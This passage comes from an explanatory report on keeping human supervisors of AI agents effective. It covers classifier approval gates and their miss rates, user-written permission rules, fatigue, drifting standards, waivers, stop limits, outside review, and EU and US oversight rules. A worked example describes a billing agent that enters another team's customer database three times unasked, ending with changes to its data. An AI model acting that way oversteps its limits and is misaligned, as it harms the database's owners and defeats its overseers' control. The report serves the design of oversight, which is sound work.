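| Caper, running in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper, running separately | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells. But Caper used the same model, which suggests that the large gap when harm was concealed came from seeing the commands' effects. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones when it had no record of effects, and 1.0% when it had one.

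Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network. They didn't test attackers who know about Caper and delay the harm. A person approving a command might benefit from the same record of its effects, but the experiment involved no human reviewers.

### Complacency about the classifier

People who trust a classifier may stop checking the agent's work themselves. How much this matters depends on how much the classifier misses. Suppose a careful supervisor catches half of the dangerous actions, and the supervisor's misses are unrelated to the classifier's. If the classifier catches 89%, as Anthropic's did in its own experiment, the two together would catch 94.5%, and that share would fall by only 5.5 percentage points if the supervisor stopped checking. On AmPermBench's ambiguous requests, where auto mode stopped 19%, the two together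 would catch 59.5%, and the share would fall by 40.5 points.

A supervisor may also think the classifier checks more than it does. Someone who assumes it has approved every file edit could skip reviewing the changes that Claude Code leaves to version control.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a first indication of how people respond when software filters the approval prompts they see. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked only about the ten actions that a model had not already allowed, which included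 all seven that went too far. A third group wrote their own rules in advance.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The filter removed eight harmless prompts, but people who had it did not block more of the excessive actions that remained. The low-prevalence effect would predict an improvement, because excessive actions made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for people who were asked about every action. People with the filter also spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8, perhaps because the easy prompts were gone. The small drop in blocking could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence of complacency. With only 18 actions, participants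 also had little time to get tired or learn to trust the filter.

Researchers could test for complacency by having supervisors use a classifier for several months and planting faults in work it had allowed. If these supervisors caught fewer of the faults than colleagues who worked without a classifier, they would have relaxed too much.

### Rules that users write themselves

Standing rules could save attention by letting people make a decision once. In Yan's third group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. But after statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive activity than people who approved each action individually.

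Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When the prompts came, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why writing rules made people more willing to approve. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. People who chose "never" also saw fewer prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the group that wrote rules blocked less overall, even counting everything the "never" rules stopped.

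The groups also weren't fully random, since Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Some participants may have wanted the $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked the assistant to buy, so the blocking rates are a poor measure of carelessness, though all three groups faced the same offer.

The "never" rules did work, blocking 31 excessive actions without taking anyone's attention at the time. A company that wants rules to reduce its supervisors' workload therefore needs to make some firm decisions in advance, because supervisors have much the same job if the agent must ask them about everything important.

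### Clearer displays

Supervisors might also find more faults if the agent's record were easier to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. In the first study, participants found the existing record of steps and screenshots long and repetitive. The second study compared three kinds of summary, and participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. A flowchart can make the overall approach look reasonable while hiding a mistake in one step.

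For the third study, the researchers built a display that lists requirements and assumptions and links each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
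| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms with the new display, in which people rejected a correct answer. The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display may have made people faster, though with 12 participants that could be chance. People were also more confident about the errors they missed when they used it.

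The green check marks beside completed requirements may explain some of this confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could get a check mark when the agent had wrongly judged it complete. One participant accepted a result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Caper's record avoids this problem because it shows what a command did rather than relying on the agent's reasoning. Researchers could give check marks only to requirements confirmed by independent evidence, such as Caper's record, and then measure whether people catch more errors.

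### Breaks, shifts and rotation

Organizations can also change when and how people review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several such changes for supervisors of AI agents, but their position paper doesn't test them.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Laboratory experiments and studies of radiologists | Agents have to wait or run unwatched |
| Shift limits | Radiologists' error records | More staff and more handovers |
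| Rotation | Laboratory comparisons of rest with a change of task | The new supervisor lacks context |
| Review in batches | A proposal for AI agents | Harm may happen before the review |
| Recording one's own view first | A proposal based on work with other AI systems | Extra time for every decision |
| Outcome feedback | Laboratory trials and one study of coding agents without a comparison group | Someone has to find out which approvals were wrong |

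Breaks make people feel better, but it's less certain that they prevent mistakes in skilled work. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 mammography readers examined 40 cases over nearly two hours, and 21 of them took a break. Those who didn't rated their fatigue higher (44 against 33 out of 100) and blinked more slowly, but both groups judged 87% of cases correctly. The median share of cancers detected fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second among readers without a break, and stayed at 92.3% among those with one. The drop could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't assign breaks at random. Nearly half the cases were also cancers, whereas people supervising AI agents rarely see dangerous actions.

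Airport screeners often have to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and some cervical screening rules require one every 10 to 15. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against mandatory breaks for breast screening, because the experts in their study chose their own breaks and didn't miss more cancers during long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues prefer enforced breaks, which still work when a supervisor's judgement has declined so far that they don't notice they need one. Supervisors with agents waiting may also feel less free to stop than radiologists do. A company could let supervisors choose their breaks at first and enforce breaks only if they catch fewer planted faults late in a session.

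The case for limiting very long shifts is somewhat stronger. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their first reading differed in a major way from the final one in 2% of cases during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major errors in longer shifts and late in a shift. Neither study assigned shifts at random, so harder cases or busier departments could account for some of the difference.

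Two reviewers could also work through the same batch in opposite orders, so that the cases one sees when tired, the other sees early. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of more than a million women in English breast screening and found no benefit in short sessions. The experts' detection didn't decline as they worked, so there was little for the change in order to correct.

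Rotation means moving supervisors to another task, or having them do the same task without AI for a while. In Helton and Russell's laboratory experiment, complete rest restored attention better than a change of task, so moving from one agent's log to another's should help less than a break. Working without AI also maintains the skills supervisors need to recognize a fault. But a replacement supervisor may not know what the user told the agent an hour earlier, and may approve something the previous supervisor would have stopped.

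### Batches, first impressions and feedback

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and the supervisor then examines all the changes together. This makes related actions easier to judge and lets the supervisor start with the riskiest changes. But if a batch contains 20 actions, a single careless approval lets all 20 through.

Batches also work only for changes that nobody needs to stop immediately. Wu and colleagues tested a file system that showed an agent its own changes after each command so that it could undo them. Of the coding tasks with a hidden risk, 21.2% ended in harm, slightly more than without any check, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent. In this test the agent did the checking, but a human reviewing the changes after the password was sent couldn't take it back either.

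Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. For instance, before opening a plan, a supervisor could list the files that should change and any that must not, and software could point out where the plan departs from the list. If each list takes 20 seconds, this would take less than two minutes a day for five plans but more than half an hour for 100 approval prompts, so it suits plans and high-stakes actions better.

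Mitchell and colleagues also suggest interrupting important decisions to ask supervisors questions such as what evidence would change their minds. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Supervisors who answer the same question many times a day could also start typing the same answer out of habit.

Outcome feedback shows supervisors which of their approvals were wrong. In laboratory monitoring tasks, it reduced the loss of sensitivity. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after they saw their first results, though practice may have helped too. Feedback is harder to provide at work because many bad approvals do no visible harm for weeks. If 1% of a supervisor's approvals are mistakes and an auditor rechecks 20 a week at random, the supervisor will wait about five weeks on average for the first correction.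 An auditor who rechecked mainly risky actions would find mistakes sooner, and planted faults can provide feedback every day.

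## Keeping standards stable: written rules, outside review and law

Sleep and a clearer screen won't correct a supervisor whose standard has shifted, because they will still find the same actions acceptable. To notice the shift, they need to compare their judgement with something outside it, such as a written rule or the judgement of a reviewer from another team.

Review by close colleagues may not help much. Suppose a whole team has come to accept most changes outside its project, and each member now objects to only 16% of them. Adding a second reviewer from the same team, judging independently, would raise the share stopped to 29%. One outsider who still held the original standard would stop 84%. The team is also unlikely to notice that its standard has slipped, because its members agree with one another and teach the same standard to newcomers.

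The case for the remedies comes from the shuttle program, exam boards and reasoning about what each remedy changes, not from trials with people who supervise AI agents.

### A written standard with worked cases

People can disagree about what counts as touching in a rule such as "the agent must not touch other systems". People at NASA narrowed their idea of an engine failure until a cracked blade no longer counted as one. Worked cases make a rule harder to reinterpret in this way. One might read: "While fixing an invoice, the agent opens the customer database to look up an address. Nobody asked it to. Stop it, even though it changed nothing, because the people who run the database don't know the agent is there." The most useful cases are those that only just break the rule or only just comply with it, with an explanation of each verdict.

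Such a standard interrupts normalization of deviance by giving the team something fixed to compare each new departure with. The answers that English exam boards mark in advance serve a similar purpose, though nobody has shown that marking stays consistent because of them.

A written standard can also be too rigid. People discover some of their criteria only by judging cases, so a team's first standard will contain mistakes. If a rule blocks harmless work every day and nobody can change it, people will work around it, and the document will no longer describe what anyone does. The team could revise the standard every three months, as long as it compares each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

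### Waivers that expire

A waiver is written permission to depart from the standard in a particular case. It should describe the departure, give evidence that it is safe, name who is responsible for it, and set an expiry date. Unlike an allow-rule in Claude Code, a waiver ends unless someone renews it, so exceptions don't become permanent through neglect.

Renewal helps only if the owner compares each request with the original standard. A team that raises its limit on unreviewed code from 100 lines to 619 in ten small steps never makes a request that looks large. If the form had to state the total change from the original standard, the tenth request would be listed as a 519% increase.

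Waivers fail when the owner renews them only because they signed last time. A high renewal rate doesn't prove that this is happening, since the requests may all have been good. An auditor could test for it by submitting a renewal request with no evidence behind it. The company could also allow only two renewals, after which the team must either fix the problem that made the waiver necessary or propose a change to the standard.

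### Limits that force a stop

Before deployment, a team can agree on events that will suspend the agent, such as any change to another team's data. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations define in advance what counts as an incident and specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials. People who decide this early haven't yet been reassured by months without incident and aren't under deadline pressure. These events also suspend the agent even when nothing went wrong, which interrupts the habit of treating a lack of harm as proof of safety.

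Software should enforce the limit if the agent works faster than people can react. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), examines failures that include oversight that becomes overloaded before humans can intervene.

Setting the limit involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent enters other systems without being asked, at random times but on average once every two months, and an update then raises the rate to twice a month.

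| Limit | Months with a stop before the update | Months with a stop after the update |
|---|---|---|
| One unrequested access in a month | 39% | 86% |
| Two unrequested accesses in a month | 9% | 59% |

The stricter limit would probably catch the change in its first month, but until then it would stop the agent nearly five times a year, compared with about once a year for the looser limit.

Frequent stops give the team a reason to raise the limit. If its members can raise it themselves after each stop, it will rise as NASA's limit on acceptable damage did. Someone outside the team should therefore decide when the agent may restart, and record why.

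### Reviewers from outside the team

An outside reviewer hasn't spent months watching the agent, so their standards haven't drifted with the team's. They should judge a sample of actions before they see what the team decided, and they need the original records rather than the team's analysis. NASA's senior reviewers relied on analysis from the teams they were reviewing. Passi and Singh want organizations to insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions.

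The sample has to be large enough. If 5% of a team's approvals break the original standard, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. With 60, the chance is 95%.

Outsiders may lack the expertise to judge what they see. In the fruit-fly case, a reviewer who didn't know how the laboratory calculates its averages could easily have approved the agent's result. They may also object to changes that the work requires. If most of their objections are mistaken, the team will learn to ignore them, as hospital staff ignore an unreliable alarm.

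A reviewer from another team that does similar work would understand more of the work. But that team may have used the same agent for as long and drifted in the same direction, so the reviewer should also judge the worked cases from the original standard. Reviewers who stay for years can become insiders too, which is a reason to replace them from time to time.

### Separating those who approve from those who gain

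Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A developer who wants a fix finished tonight has a motive to judge the agent's shortcut acceptable, and can easily justify it on moral grounds when a customer is waiting.

Full separation is difficult in daily work because the supervisor is often the user and knows best what they asked for. The decision to change the standard is easier to separate. For example, a developer can approve a command while someone else decides whether such commands need approval.

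That other person may be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose letting an agent use another system would save $200 a day but carries a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a $50,000 loss. The average loss is $50 a day, so the company would gain $150 a day on average. A security officer who gets blamed for losses but no credit for savings would refuse. A developer who gets the credit but not the blame would agree even if the risk were ten times as high, when the company would lose $300 a day on average. The final decision should go to someone who is held responsible for both delays and losses.

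### Protected dissent

A single objector can disturb a team's shared confidence. To protect objectors, a company has to make sure they don't lose a good performance rating or their next assignment for speaking up. This protection interrupts both normalization of deviance and diffusion of responsibility.

Before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers warned their managers, who overruled them, so freedom to speak isn't enough. An objection should go to someone outside the chain of people who want the work done, and that person should have to answer in writing by a fixed date. If an action can't be undone, the agent should wait for the answer before taking it.

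Dissent can also become routine. If a team appoints someone to argue the other side at every meeting, colleagues may learn to discount whatever that person says. And if everyone's standards have drifted, nobody will object, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the original standard is still in place.

### Three visits to a neighbouring system

Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing software. The written standard restricts it to billing, but its login also opens the customer database, which another team runs. Over two months the agent enters the database three times without being asked, and the billing team accepts this each time.

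| Date | What the agent did | Why the billing team accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Read one customer's address to correct an invoice | It changed nothing |
| March 24 | Read 400 addresses to check their format | It had read addresses before |
| April 28 | Corrected 12 addresses | The corrections were right |

Each visit goes only a little further than the last, but the agent started with no permitted access, and by the third visit it is changing another team's data. The supervisors noticed all three visits, so paying closer attention wouldn't have helped. Written rules, outside review and law would each have left a different record.

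| Safeguard | What the record would show | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A breach on March 3 that matches a worked case | The supervisor, who reports it |
| Waiver | Permission to read one address per invoice until March 31, which doesn't cover the bulk read or the corrections | The database's owner, who grants or refuses it |
| Stop limit of two unrequested accesses in a month | A suspension on March 24, if nobody has granted a waiver | The head of engineering, who decides on a restart |
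| Outside review | Three visits in one list, each going further than the last | The reviewer, who reports to the head of engineering |
| Separate roles | A request from the billing team and a decision by someone else | The database's owner |
| Protected dissent | A developer's objection on March 3 and the written reply | The head of engineering, who has to answer it |

The safeguards can interfere with one another. Under the waiver, the March 3 visit no longer counts toward the stop limit, so the bulk read on March 24 counts as only the first unrequested access that month and doesn't suspend the agent. The company could prevent this by suspending the agent immediately after any access beyond a waiver's terms.

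The database's owner should decide first whether to change the standard, because their team would have to deal with any damage. The billing team should make its case, and the outside reviewer should comment. But the owner gains nothing from faster invoices and may refuse too readily, so the head of engineering, who is responsible for both teams, should settle any disagreement.

Relaxing the rule may be the right decision. If the agent can't correct invoices without addresses, the owner could give it a tool that returns one address at a time and still forbid bulk reads and changes. This revision would be sound because a newcomer could check the reason for it. The billing team's own reasons were essentially that the agent had done it before and nothing had gone wrong.

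If the database belonged to a different company, the first company could not settle the question alone. Reid and colleagues point out that when several organizations put agents into a shared environment, each loses control of the whole system, and they need to agree on shared rules.

### Fatigue rules for nuclear operators and pilots

Regulators limit working hours in some trades with a longer history of supervising machines. In 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limited reactor operators to 16 working hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days. A plant could waive the limits only if a shift manager found a waiver necessary for safety or security and a supervisor assessed the worker face to face. An FAA rule that took effect in 2014 gave pilots on US passenger airlines at least ten hours of rest before duty.

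It is hard to show that such rules prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare. If a rule cut the expected number from one a decade to one every two decades, the chance of a decade without an accident would rise from 37% to 61%. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked. Radiologists' error records give some support for limiting very long shifts.

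Limits on working hours reduce tiredness, but a well-rested operator's standards may still have shifted. US reactor operators have also long had to pass regular operating tests, and airline pilots have regular proficiency checks. These tests mainly measure skill, but they give regulators evidence about the same person over time. Employers of AI supervisors rarely have such evidence.

### The EU's AI Act

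The European Union's 2024 AI Act has two main provisions on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Many coding agents that write ordinary business software probably aren't high-risk under the Act.

*Article 14* mainly concerns how providers build a system. The system must let the people who oversee it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. In the experiments with colored dots, a warning didn't stop people's idea of blue from shifting. A provider also has little influence over how many agents a customer assigns to each supervisor.

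The article comes closest to requiring an independent second judgement in its rule on certain biometric identifications. At least two competent people must separately verify the result before anyone acts on it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations can still arrange their own staff and resources as they choose. A company could therefore satisfy this duty by appointing a well-trained supervisor, without checking months later whether that person still catches faults.

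Neither article, as adopted in 2024, requires anyone to measure supervisors' performance over time. The Act does require oversight to be effective, and a regulator might eventually ask for such measurements as proof. But according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), effective oversight is still difficult to define, and tests of compliance will be complex.

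These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them came into force on July 27, 2026. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers, which companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives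 reports from the other three.

The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

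The controls are relevant to cases like the billing agent's. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published commitments are about models and controls, but none requires companies to measure how well human supervisors perform over time. An auditor could reasonably include this in an audit, since a person who approves an agent's actions is one of the controls. The accord also doesn't cover the many other companies that use agents.

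Outside auditors bring the same difficulties as other outside reviewers. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could profit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can prefer one that is easy to satisfy, and an auditor who returns every year may come to accept what the company accepts.

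Prosecutors may have more influence on ordinary companies. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. One of its officials encouraged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their impact in real time and welcome independent testing. A company could offer its supervisors' catch rates as evidence that it takes supervision seriously, but the announcement doesn't mention measuring them.

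### When a duty of oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often can't provide the oversight the rules expect, yet their presence makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It also lets the people who chose the system shift blame to the person watching it.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. A company that used such testers as its safeguard could still say truthfully that a person approved every command. An executive who would never have deployed the agent without supervision might then deploy it because of supervision that hardly works.

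Green's argument is weaker against duties that give supervisors real power. Article 26 requires that supervisors have authority and support, and a supervisor who can stop an agent may prevent some harm even if they miss a lot. Whether the duty helps overall depends on how much more risk a company takes because of it. Suppose an agent would cause 100 harmful events a year without a supervisor, and the supervisor stops 14 of them. If the company feels safe enough to give the agent twice as much work, and the supervisor stops the same share of 200 harmful events, 172 get through.

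Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review the decision. For AI agents, a similar rule might require a company to publish what share of planted faults its supervisors catch, both before relying on those supervisors and every year afterward. The company would have a reason to plant easy faults, so someone else would need to choose them.

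Passi and Singh also want to stop treating the user as the main safety mechanism, and they divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, provide practical controls with guidance on how to use them, and show the information that matters for the task instead of everything. Deployers should do three things:

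- secure audit rights and set procedures for reporting incidents, including cases where an agent reached an acceptable result by an unacceptable method;
- give the people responsible for oversight the time, training and authority to do it, and count it as part of their job;
- provide oversight at several levels, with controls for individual users, review practices for teams and audits for the whole organization.

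These recommendations come from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and wider research on oversight. Passi and Singh didn't test whether the recommendations keep standards stable. The second addresses Green's concern most directly, because supervisors with no time to read what they approve will miss faults however much authority they have. The third could help against shared drift, but only if the people at the higher levels look at the agent's actions themselves instead of relying on the team's account.
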